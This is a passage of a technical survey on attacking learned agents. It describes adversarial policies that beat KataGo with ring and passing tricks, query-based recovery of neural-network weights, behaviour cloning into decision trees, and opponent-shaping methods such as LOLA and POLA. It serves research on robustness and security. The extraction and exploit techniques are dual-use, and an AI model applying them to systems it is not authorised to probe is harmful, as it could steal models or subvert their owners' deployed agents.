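KataGo had learned by playing against itself, while the adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own side of each game because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. Ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent chooses moves in the same way as the searcher, but the adversary's search queries the victim's network for a move whenever it is the victim's turn.

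Suppose a trap loses to the correct reply, but the victim's network misses that reply 80% of the time. The best normal move gives the adversary a 10% chance of winning. A search that assumes the correct reply gives the trap no chance and rejects it, but the adversary's search gives it an 80% chance of success, so the adversary plays it.

A newly initialised adversary would lose almost every game against the full-strength network, which would make it hard to learn how to win. Wang and colleagues therefore started with earlier, weaker versions of KataGo and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary was winning more than half its games. Later they also increased the victim's search. They could use the earlier versions because KataGo's developers had published its whole training history, which someone attacking a closed program would usually lack.

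### Two weaknesses

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's latest network playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game ends when both players pass, and the scoring rules for computer play don't remove stones that human players would agree are dead. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games, although in every game it estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% after its last move.

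A human might say that KataGo had really won those games. Timbers and colleagues, whose method found a similar trick against another Go program, point out that human players would have awarded that program the win. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo was trained under these rules and that they configured it to use them. They also patched KataGo so that it could pass only when passing could no longer change the result. The *passing adversary* then lost all 1,000 of its games.

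Repeating the attack on the patched program produced an adversary with a completely different strategy. It won all 1,048 games against the patched network without search and 95.7% of games against the patched program with 4,096 visits per move. Against the unpatched program, it won 97.3% at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million. The last figure comes from 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%. At 10 million visits, each move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, so more search isn't a practical defence.

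This adversary sets up a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring and captures it. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network passes information around the ring, counts the same liberties several times, and so rates the ring as safe.

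The *ring adversary* played more than 2,300 public games on an online server and was ranked as a beginner. A program that beat KataGo by playing better Go would beat beginners too, so the adversary's wins against KataGo must come from a specific weakness in KataGo.

Training the ring adversary took about a million games and 14% as much computation as training KataGo. If the adversary made 100 moves per game, with 600 visits per move and roughly one query per visit, it queried the victim's network about 60 billion times. That many queries would be expensive for anyone paying per query, but they would cover only a negligible share of Go's possible states.

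### Querying the network or the whole player

When KataGo searches, its network is only one part of its policy. The adversary usually queries only the network, so it predicts what KataGo would do without searching. Wang and colleagues also tested a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns. This predicts KataGo's moves far better, but multiplies the computation by the number of visits in KataGo's search. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for KataGo, a single adversary move would take about 2.5 million network evaluations.

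They compared the two versions using the passing adversary against KataGo with 8 visits:

| What the adversary's search simulates | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's network alone | 15% |
| KataGo's network and search | 88% |

The adversary's own network was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from predicting the victim more accurately. Letting the version that queried only the victim's network search more positions did not help. In the trap example, suppose 8 visits of search reduce the victim's chance of missing the correct reply from 80% to 5%. An adversary that queries only the network will still estimate that the trap works 80% of the time, however long it searches, while one that simulates the whole player will find that the normal move is better.

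The advantage of full simulation was limited. Against KataGo with 16 visits, the passing adversary won only 8% of games even with full simulation. It had trained only against opponents without search, and its strategy rarely worked here, even with better predictions. Full simulation did not improve the ring adversary's results at up to 128 victim visits, because the version that used less computation already won nearly every game.

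Simulating only part of the victim's search may still help when the victim searches heavily. Wang and colleagues took five positions in which the ring adversary had lost a winning advantage against KataGo with a million visits. Simulating 10 visits of the victim's search corrected the mistake in two positions, 100 visits corrected it in three, and 100,000 corrected it in all five. Simulating 100 visits adds about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, far fewer than the victim's million.

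### From one program to others, and to people

The ring adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two superhuman programs it had never trained against. Its search still predicted KataGo's moves, so it repeatedly mispredicted these opponents' moves. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

People could use the weakness much more reliably. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert player, studied the adversary's game records and then, without computer assistance, won 14 of 15 games against the top KataGo bot on an online server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the ring attack against KataGo and several other programs.

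Discovering the strategy required queries, but a player could learn it from recorded games alone. An attacker could therefore develop a strategy against an open program and use it on a closed one that doesn't allow such queries.

### Defences so far

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. By May 2023, the original ring adversary lost all 400 games against the new network at 1,600 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

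Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. One defence alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. This tested whether the convolutional design caused the ring weakness.

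| Defence | New attack | Victim's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

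In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. The attack took 6% as much computation as training KataGo.

The defences made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games at 65,536 visits. After the nine rounds of defence, a newly trained adversary won 81% at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. Still, no defence stopped every new attack, and the new rings looked so similar to the old ones that a person could handle them all in much the same way.

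The vision transformer's failure shows that this weakness is not limited to convolutional networks. Tseng and colleagues think the likely cause is training through self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never learn to judge the rings correctly. They also found that defending against any one attack takes little computation. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so a faster way of finding attacks might make a thorough defence practical. Their newest test used a network from May 2024, so it does not show whether later versions of KataGo are still vulnerable.

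### What seeing inside the player adds

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on positions with a complete ring and on nearly identical positions in which moving or recolouring one or two stones broke the ring. A few groups of units in the network's 26th layer responded very differently to the two kinds of position. The same groups had also changed in versions of KataGo trained on ring positions. This suggests where to look for the fault, although earlier layers also differed and the root cause may lie there. The researchers knew what to compare only because the ring adversary had already revealed the weakness.

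Casper and colleagues trained football adversaries that had internal information about the victim from the start. Those that saw the victim's activations did best and needed about a tenth of the training. Adversaries that saw only the victim's action probabilities and its estimate of how well it was doing also outperformed those that saw just the pitch, but by less.

Both players in that game see the same pitch, and the victim's activations depend only on what it sees. An adversary with a copy of the victim's network could therefore calculate the activations itself, so providing them speeds up learning without revealing anything hidden. In poker, activations could reveal the victim's cards. An adversary that used the activations might then win a lot without showing that the victim was exploitable under the normal rules.

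The advantage was smaller or absent in the other experiments. When Casper and colleagues trained adversaries to make the small language model GPT-2 produce toxic text, giving them access to its activations sped up training but hardly changed the final result. They also found no clear benefit from using such adversaries to make a simulated running robot more robust.

A comparison in the board game Diplomacy tests a different advantage, starting from the victim's own networks. Players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe, and everyone's orders take effect at once. A player's orders for a single turn can often be combined in more than 10^20 ways. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, built a program called DORA that decisively beat top human players in a two-player version. They then trained other programs to exploit it:

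| How the exploiting program learned | Win rate against DORA |
|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning, with DORA as a black box | 77.0% |
| Started from DORA's networks and kept training all of them | 90.5% |
| Started from DORA's networks but trained only the one that judges positions | 65.7% |

Queries and search, rather than white-box access, may account for much of the 13.5-point difference between the first two rows. Unlike the program in the first row, those in the second and third used a learning algorithm that searched one turn ahead and queried DORA for its policy at every turn. DORA's networks were not enough by themselves, since the program in the third row did worse than the one that treated DORA as a black box. Isolating the value of the networks would require running the same algorithm with and without them as a starting point.

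### When the search finds nothing

The original ring adversary lost all 400 of its games against the retrained KataGo, so its win rate is below about 0.75% at 95% confidence. This bound doesn't apply to other opponents, and a further-trained version of the same adversary soon won nearly half its games at a higher level of search.

The search can fail if the adversary starts out too weak to win any games. Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against a chess program at several stages of the program's development. The adversary learned to beat an early version but not the later ones. The later versions still had weaknesses, since even the final one, using search, could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5 of its difficulty settings. Timbers and colleagues believe the adversary failed because it never won by chance and so had no successes to learn from. They suggest first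 training its network on games the victim plays against itself, so that it starts with some ability to play.

An adversary can also stop improving before it finds a strong strategy. During Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds, three versions of KataGo seemed robust because the adversaries trained against them won few games. But the adversary from the final round could beat all three, even when they searched heavily. The earlier adversaries had learned poor strategies, and the three versions were probably no more robust than the last version.

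The starting point can determine which weakness the search finds. Wang and colleagues started one adversary from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, and it found a flaw in their own patch to KataGo. Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave them alone. The patch stopped KataGo from passing, so KataGo eventually had to move in a standoff and lose its stones. This adversary beat the patched program but lost to the original.

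Other methods search for situations rather than training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for varied game settings in which an agent does badly. It needs no gradients or training and isn't limited to one type of agent. Such a method might find weaknesses that a trained adversary misses, but finding a bad position doesn't show that an opponent could bring it about. For example, Wang and colleagues built a position by hand that looks quite unlike anything from a real game. Black can force a win from it with a simple strategy, yet KataGo loses as Black 40% of the time when playing itself.

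Sometimes the search stops too early. Wang and colleagues ended the extra training of their ring adversary at a 47% win rate because of a conference deadline, while the rate was still rising. They roughly estimate that reaching 90% would have taken about 10,000 days on a single graphics processor, nearly nine times what they had used for the extra training.

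## Reconstructing a neural network from its answers

The Go adversary queried KataGo's network about 60 billion times without learning its weights, because it needed only KataGo's moves. For some smaller networks, a few million well-chosen queries are enough to recover the weights, or an equivalent set. If the recovered network is accurate enough, the learner can then do whatever white-box access allows, such as computing gradients or attempting proofs.

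### Finding one neuron

Suppose a network has one input and one neuron, and returns f(x) = max(0, 2x − 1). The learner knows that there is a single neuron but not the numbers 2 and −1. It makes four queries:

| x | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The output rises by 0, then 1, then 2. One ReLU neuron can produce only two slopes, so these must be 0 and 2, and the change must happen between x = 0 and x = 1. The line through the last two points is 2x − 1, which reaches zero at x = 0.5, so the output bends there and has a slope of 2 from then on. The learner now has the whole function.

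The bend marks the input at which the neuron switches between inactive and active. A larger ReLU network is also linear wherever no neuron switches, so every bend in its output comes from a neuron switching. With two inputs, a neuron such as max(0, 2x + 3y − 1) switches along the line 2x + 3y = 1. Since the other neurons don't switch there, the slope of the output changes across the line by 2v in the x direction and 3v in the y direction, where v is the neuron's effect on the output. The learner doesn't know v, but dividing one change by the other cancels it and gives the ratio of the weights, 2 to 3.

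### Networks that behave identically

No query can distinguish max(0, 2x − 1) from 0.5 · max(0, 4x − 2), because the two are equal for every x. In general, for any positive c,

max(0, c · z) = c · max(0, z)

Therefore, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and its constant term by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. Reordering the neurons in a layer also has no effect on behaviour, if each neuron keeps its own connections. A layer of 128 neurons has about 10^215 possible orders, but a learner interested in behaviour doesn't need to know which one the original used.

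*Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) proves that queries can often determine everything else, including the number of layers. The proof requires the switching boundaries of any two connected neurons to cross somewhere. If two neurons in successive layers are never active together, for example, a small change to the weight between them has no effect on the output, so no query can reveal the weight's exact value.

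A neuron's sign matters, but it is hard to see. The neurons max(0, 2x − 1) and max(0, 1 − 2x) are active on opposite sides of 0.5, yet the slope changes by 2 there in both cases:

max(0, 2x − 1) = max(0, 1 − 2x) + 2x − 1

A neuron active on one side of a bend differs from one active on the other side only by a straight line, which other neurons could supply. The bend therefore shows where a neuron switches but not its sign, meaning which side is active. A layer of 256 neurons has 2^256 possible combinations of signs.

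### Working through the layers

Rolnick and Körding's algorithm searches along random lines for bends in the network's output and finds the direction of the boundary at each bend. The boundary of a first-layer neuron runs straight through the whole input space. The boundary of a deeper neuron changes direction where it crosses that of an earlier neuron, and the algorithm uses the size of the change to calculate the weight between the two. In experiments, it recovered the first layer of networks with two to four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks.

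Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treat the task as breaking a cipher, since many ciphers also alternate linear and nonlinear steps. Once their method has recovered the first layer, it can calculate that layer's output for any input and then attack the second layer in much the same way. But an error of one in a million in the first layer can become one in 10,000 in the second, which may be enough to prevent recovery of the third. The method therefore refines its estimate of each layer before moving on.

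The largest example was a network for recognising handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and about 100,000 weights. Recovering it took about 3 million queries and less than an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most 2^−25, or about 0.00000003, on any input in the normal range. The method required the network's raw output at 64-bit precision, permission to submit any input and knowledge of the architecture.

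In the general case, the method still had to try sign combinations one by one. Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues (2023) found a faster way in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. Starting from a bend, they nudge the input in two opposite directions, chosen to affect the target neuron much more than its neighbours. On the active side, the neuron passes the change on to later layers, while on the inactive side the ReLU blocks it. The larger change in output therefore usually indicates the active side. They repeat the test at 200 points and take a majority vote, which requires 600 queries per neuron beyond those needed to find the points.

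With this and two related techniques, they recovered the signs in a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million weights. They estimate this would take 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. But they assumed the sizes of the weights were already known, and recovering those turned out to be harder than expected.

*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) explains why the 2020 method rarely got past the third layer in practice. Many neurons in the preceding layer are inactive at any given point, so each bend reveals only some of a neuron's weights, and the learner may not collect enough independent equations to find the rest. The learner can also mistake bends from deeper layers for those of the layer it is attacking.

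Liu and colleagues fixed both problems and recovered almost all the weights of networks with eight hidden layers of eight neurons each, again from raw 64-bit outputs. The copy's relative error was at most 0.036% on 73% of the input space, but this bound doesn't cover the other 27%. This was a large advance in depth, though the networks had only 64 hidden neurons.

### When the policy returns only an action

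If a policy always takes its highest-scoring action, its interface might return the raw scores, the probabilities of all the actions, the probabilities of only the most likely ones, or just the chosen action. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) recovers networks from either kind of probabilities, but leaves open the case where only the top label (here, the chosen action) is visible. PReLU units multiply only negative inputs by a learned factor, so they also produce bends.

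A learner who sees only an agent's actions can still detect a neuron. Suppose an agent cooperates when y > max(0, 2x − 1) and defects otherwise. For any x, the learner can repeatedly halve an interval of y values to find where the action changes, and 20 halvings narrow the interval to about a millionth of its original length. The boundary between the two actions is flat up to x = 0.5 and then rises with slope 2, and the bend shows where the neuron switches on.

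Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, introduced the first attack of this kind and report recovering a network with about 100,000 parameters in several hours on one processor core. The parameter count is similar to that of the 2020 result, but it can be a misleading measure of scale because each neuron has one weight for every input. According to Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, the networks in those experiments had at most four neurons, and finding the signs took exponential time.

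Carlini and Chávez-Saab's team instead follow the boundary between two labels until it bends, which happens where a neuron switches on or off. They applied this to an image classifier with 832 hidden neurons and 935,370 parameters. Their implementation took shortcuts that a real attacker could not. It calculated slopes from the network itself instead of estimating them with queries, and assumed all earlier layers had been recovered perfectly. The reported time excludes sorting the bends by neuron, which would have taken weeks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) has since made the sorting several orders of magnitude faster.

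Another difficulty is that some neurons almost never switch between active and inactive. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) shows that the number of queries needed to see one switch can grow exponentially with depth. An attacker can ignore a neuron that is always inactive, but ignoring one that is always active introduces errors that can stop the attack. The paper proposes working out the always-active neuron's contribution from bends in the next layer. The resulting copy is accurate as long as the neuron stays active.

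In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), the same team used only labels to carry out a complete attack on trained networks. Their new sign test compares the directions of the boundary on either side of each bend and usually needs no further queries. In a separate experiment with 50 bends per neuron and accurate data about earlier layers, it found 506 of 510 signs, while the 2024 method found 337. The complete attack recovered every neuron except those active on at most 1% of random inputs.

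The table compares the resources needed to recover several networks. A "raw output" is an exact numerical score, and the weight counts exclude the constant terms.

| Method | Network | Answer to each query | Queries | Queries per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolnick and Körding | 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 | Raw output | 4.2 million | 20,000 |
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 10 inputs, two hidden layers of 10 | Raw output | 66,000 | 310 |
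| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov | 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 | Raw output | 3 million | 30 |
| Ito and colleagues | 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 16 | Label only | 5.3 billion | 395,000 |
| Ito and colleagues | 784 inputs, six hidden layers of 16 | Label only | 106 billion | 7.6 million |

The label-only attacks use almost all their queries to collect bends. Each bend requires about 265,000 queries, because the learner has to measure the boundary's direction in 784 dimensions on both sides of the bend. At 1,000 queries a second, the attack on the four-layer network would take two months, and the one on the six-layer network more than three years.

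The copies chose the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 test inputs. These inputs were random noise, but the networks had learned to classify pictures of digits or clothing, so agreement on real pictures might be higher or lower. Even if the labels always matched, the scores could differ, because doubling every score, or adding the same amount to each, leaves every label unchanged.

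### Random actions, memory and other obstacles

If a policy samples its actions, the learner has to estimate probabilities before it can look for bends. Estimating one probability to within a millionth at 95% confidence takes about 1.8 trillion samples, by the inequality used for the three-row table. Rolnick and Körding acknowledge that adding noise to a network's output stops their method from working. An interface that returns the exact probabilities avoids this problem, even if the agent samples its actions.

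These attacks also assume a network without memory. To adapt them, a learner would need to be able to reset the network and would have to treat each sequence of observations as one long input. Every time step would then add at least one layer to the calculation, and depth already makes recovery difficult. Many networks with memory also use smooth functions, such as the sigmoid, which lack the sharp bends these attacks rely on.

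Reconstruction also depends on which inputs the learner can choose. If a Go program accepts only legal positions, the learner cannot measure a slope in the usual way, by changing an input slightly. The task is harder still with only recorded play, because the learner cannot choose any inputs. Canales-Martínez and colleagues cite a 1993 proof by Blum and Rivest that even deciding whether some three-neuron network fits a given set of inputs and outputs is NP-complete.

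Modern networks often contain components other than ReLU layers. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) extends weight recovery to a gated component common in language models, but only for the component by itself, not for a complete model.

Results can also depend heavily on the type of unit. The method in *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) had access to gradients, hidden activations and even the original weights. On the paper's largest artificial network, it recovered none of the neurons in the deepest hidden layer when the units were ordinary ReLUs, but 51 to 57 when they were leaky ReLUs, which let through a small part of each negative input.

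### Copying behaviour instead of weights

A learner who only wants similar behaviour can train a new model on the original's answers. The copy can have a different architecture, and the learner needs neither exact scores nor unusual inputs. However, the learner has evidence of agreement between the two models only for the kinds of input tested.

An agent's inputs depend on its own actions. Suppose a copy of the agent has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step in familiar situations, but after its first mistake it stays in unfamiliar situations, where it always acts wrongly. Over 100 steps, it would act wrongly about 37 times on average. If it returned to familiar situations after each mistake, the average would be one.

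DAgger, an algorithm that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, reduces this problem by querying the original in situations that the copy reaches:

1. Train a copy on situations the original encountered and the actions it took.
2. Let the copy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Query the original for its action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the training data, train a new copy and repeat.

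This teaches the copy to recover from its own mistakes, but a strategic opponent may still steer it into situations that DAgger never reached.

### Turning a network into a decision tree

The copy can also be easier to analyse than the original. A *decision tree*, for example, asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle, and each path through the questions ends in an action. When every question compares one input with a threshold, the tree divides the observations into boxes and takes a single action in each. A computer can combine these boxes with the rules of the environment and try to prove that a property holds in every possible game.

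VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), adapts DAgger to train such trees. It gives each situation a weight:

weight = estimated value of the best action − estimated value of the worst action

For example, if the best and worst actions have estimated values of 10 and 9.9, a mistake matters little and the weight is 0.1. If the values are 10 and 0, the weight is 10, so a small tree uses its limited number of questions where mistakes matter a lot. The estimates come from the original network, so VIPER needs more than the network's chosen actions.

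Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on Atari Pong, a simpler toy version of Pong, and cart-pole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. The trees performed as well as the networks they were trained on. The researchers proved that the toy Pong tree never loses, that the cart-pole tree keeps the system stable, and that the Atari tree is robust to small changes in its input. These are small control problems, and Atari Pong used a short description of the game's state instead of the raw screen.

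### What a proof about the tree establishes

If the tree replaces the network, the proof applies to the agent in use, provided that the model of the environment is accurate. If the network stays in use, it may do things that the tree never does. Suppose a proof shows that the tree always brakes when an obstacle is within 10 metres. The network might do the same except when the obstacle is between 7.30 and 7.31 metres away. A test could easily miss this gap, and the proof about the tree would still be correct.

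Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, criticizes VIPER's analysis. VIPER trains the tree on situations that the tree itself reaches, which can differ from those the network reaches. This helps the tree earn more reward, but close agreement with the network in those situations doesn't show how well the tree describes the network in the situations the network reaches.

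Good performance and close imitation are also different goals. If the network makes a dangerous mistake, a tree that avoids it drives more safely but represents the network less accurately. Bewley describes an experiment in which large decision trees matched driving policies' actions on more than 99.9% of unseen test data, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

Applying a proof about a copy to the original requires a bound on how much their outputs can differ on any relevant input. A bound like the 2^−25 for the digit network would be enough for some properties. For example, if the copy's output stays above 2^−25 throughout a region, the original's output must be positive there. Agreement on a test set, however high, cannot provide such a bound.

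## Influencing how another agent learns, with and without its parameters

Even a perfect copy of a network goes out of date if the original keeps learning. A policy determines what an agent does now, while its *learning rule* determines how experience changes that policy. Two agents can have the same policy and different learning rules. Suppose an opponent in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates half the time whatever its partner does. If it never learns, the best response is to always defect, which earns 3 points per round with the payoffs from the three-row example. But an opponent that learns will eventually defect too, and both players will then earn 1 point per round.

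An agent that anticipates this can choose its policy partly to influence what the other agent learns. Researchers call this *opponent shaping*, even when the aim is to cooperate, and they call the agent that does it the *shaper*.

### Looking one learning step ahead

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) call a program a *naive learner* if it treats its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. A naive learner adjusts its parameters in whichever direction most increases its payoff against the opponent's current policy. Their method, LOLA, adjusts them to increase its payoff against the policy the opponent will have after the opponent's next update.

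Let θ₁ be the shaper's parameters and θ₂ the opponent's, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. LOLA assumes that the opponent is a naive learner with step size η, so its next update is

Δθ₂ = η · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

If the step is small, the shaper's payoff afterwards is approximately

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + Δθ₂ · ∂V₁/∂θ₂

The opponent's step depends on θ₁, because what pays for the opponent depends on how the shaper plays. LOLA differentiates through that dependence and treats ∂V₁/∂θ₂ as a constant. If the shaper's own step size is δ, this gives

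change in θ₁ = δ · (∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η · ∂V₁/∂θ₂ · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂)

The first term is the naive learner's ordinary gradient, and the second is the effect of shaping. With many parameters, the derivatives become vectors and a matrix.

For a small example, let the opponent's only parameter be q, its probability of cooperating, which starts at 0.5. The shaper cooperates with probability 0.5 + r after the opponent cooperates and 0.5 − r after it defects. At r = 0 the shaper ignores what the opponent does, and at r = 0.5 it plays tit-for-tat. In a long game, the opponent's gradient per round is

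∂V₂/∂q = −1.5 + 7r

The opponent therefore learns to defect more often if r is zero, but to cooperate more often if r is above about 0.21. At r = 0, the factors in LOLA's update have these values:

| Factor | What it measures | Value | What the shaper needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∂V₁/∂θ₁ | Its direct gain from changing its own policy | 0 | Its own payoffs from playing the opponent |
| ∂V₁/∂θ₂ | Its gain if the opponent's parameters change | 3.5 | The opponent's parameters |
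| ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ | How its own policy affects the opponent's gradient | 7 | The opponent's parameters and payoffs |
| η | The size of the opponent's step | η | An assumption about the opponent's learning rule |

A naive learner would leave r alone, because its gradient is zero. LOLA increases r by 24.5δη and so begins to reciprocate.

White-box access to the opponent's policy gives only the parameters. Someone with all the weights may still not know whether the opponent is learning, what learning rule it uses, or what reward it is learning from.

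### Naive and LOLA learners in the prisoner's dilemma

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on agents that remember only the previous round, so five probabilities describe each policy. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. The agents calculated their gradients exactly in one version of the experiment and estimated them from sampled games in the other.

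| Both players | Gradients | Tit-for-tat | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Exact | 20.8% | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Exact | 81.0% | −1.06 |
| Naive | Sampled | 20.0% | −1.98 |
| LOLA | Sampled | 66.4% | −1.17 |

The payoffs are easier to interpret than the percentages. The 20.8% for naive pairs can't be the share that learned to cooperate, because if that share had cooperated throughout and the rest had always defected, the average payoff would have been about −1.79.

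LOLA also did better than a naive opponent, earning −1.28 to the opponent's −1.54, and both did better than two naive learners playing each other. A more elaborate version of LOLA that anticipated a LOLA opponent's update earned −1.17 against LOLA, less than the −1.04 that LOLA earned against itself.

When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. This did little harm in the prisoner's dilemma, but it led to large losses in the version of Chicken used in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022). In that game, two drivers each choose to swerve or go straight. A driver who goes straight earns 1 if the other swerves, but if both go straight, each loses 100. LOLA agents tend to go straight to teach their opponents to swerve, and when two of them played each other, they lost an average of about 86 points each.

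### Estimating the parameters from actions

For opponents that hide their parameters, Foerster and colleagues propose behaviour cloning. The shaper finds the parameters that make the opponent's observed actions most likely,

θ̂₂ = the θ₂ that maximises Σ log π(opponent's action | state)

and uses them in LOLA's update. It keeps refitting the model to the most recent actions, because the opponent keeps changing.

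"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" tests this in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent move around a small grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. If both agents take every coin they can, they average zero. Naive learners collected coins indiscriminately. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they had the opponent's true parameters, but only about 60% were when they used estimated parameters. If indiscriminate collecting gives 50%, agents using estimates achieved about a third of the improvement they achieved with the true parameters.

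These numbers need some caution because Zhao, Grosse and colleagues found bugs in the original Coin Game program and consider the original results irreproducible (*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, 2022). One bug always settled ties in favour of the red agent.

With enough data, the estimate can recover the opponent's action probabilities in frequent situations, but it can't identify the exact parameters because many sets of weights produce the same behavior. It also lags behind an opponent that learns quickly.

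### Identical behaviour, different updates

LOLA has a further problem when it uses an estimate, because its update depends on how the shaper writes down the opponent's policy. Suppose a second opponent also cooperates half the time, but its parameter is a number z, with

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

At z = 0, a small change in z changes q by only a quarter as much. Both derivatives with respect to the opponent's parameter are a quarter as large as before, so LOLA's shaping term falls from 24.5δη to about 1.5δη. The two opponents behave identically, so an observer cannot choose between the two updates. With several parameters, the update's direction can change as well as its size.

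Zhao and colleagues showed that this can decide whether LOLA learns to cooperate. In one experiment they changed only the form of the shaper's opponent model. The "transformed table" contains five numbers, like the ordinary table, but mixes them in a way that can still represent every policy. They also tested their alternative, proximal LOLA, or POLA. The table shows how often the trained agents cooperated:

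| Method | Opponent model | First round | After both cooperated | After only the opponent defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Table | 93% | 100% | 17% |
| LOLA | Neural network | 97% | 100% | 3% |
| LOLA | Transformed table | 8% | 23% | 7% |
| POLA | Table | 97% | 100% | 5% |
| POLA | Neural network | 97% | 100% | 5% |
| POLA | Transformed table | 85% | 100% | 2% |

LOLA can fail even in cases that aren't contrived. Here it worked well with an ordinary neural network and failed only with a transformation designed to cause trouble. But in a separate experiment where the agents' own policies were neural networks, LOLA agents cooperated only 41% of the time after mutual cooperation, while agents trained with an approximation of POLA did so 99% of the time.

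POLA measures changes in action probabilities instead of parameters. It predicts that the opponent will move to

the policy that maximises V₂ − β · (distance from its current policy)

where β determines how strongly the formula discourages large changes. The shaper evaluates each of its own possible policies by how well it would do after the opponent's predicted move, with a similar penalty for moving far from its current policy. Zhao and colleagues prove that if these problems have unique solutions, the new policy depends only on how the two agents behave. The shaper can then write its opponent model in any form.

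These problems are usually intractable to solve exactly, and approximating the solution takes many games. In a prisoner's dilemma where agents remembered the whole game, one POLA update took 200 steps, each with three batches of 2,000 simulated games, for a total of 1.2 million games. Fitting the opponent model took another 400,000 games against the real opponent between updates. The shaper also used the opponent's rewards to estimate the value of its position, so the opponent model replaced only the opponent's parameters. POLA with an opponent model cooperated about as well as POLA with the true parameters in this game, and slightly less well in the Coin Game.

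POLA's prediction can still be wrong, because POLA predicts the same change for both example opponents. If the first takes gradient steps on q and the second on z, with the same step size, the second changes its behaviour only one-sixteenth as fast. The shaper could tell them apart only by watching them learn.

### Training against an opponent that learns

An opponent that learns between games can also be treated as a single strategy with a very long memory, whose learning rule is part of how it responds to past play. The shaper can then search for a good response by trial and error. Lu and colleagues' method, M-FOS, does this in a *meta-game*, where each move is the choice of a policy for one whole game. The opponent updates its policy after each game, and M-FOS learns to maximise its own total payoff over a sequence of games. It does not require the opponent's rewards or a formula for the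 opponent's updates.

Lu and colleagues used the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as Foerster and colleagues, with sequences of 100 games:

| Shaper | Opponent | Shaper's payoff | Opponent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
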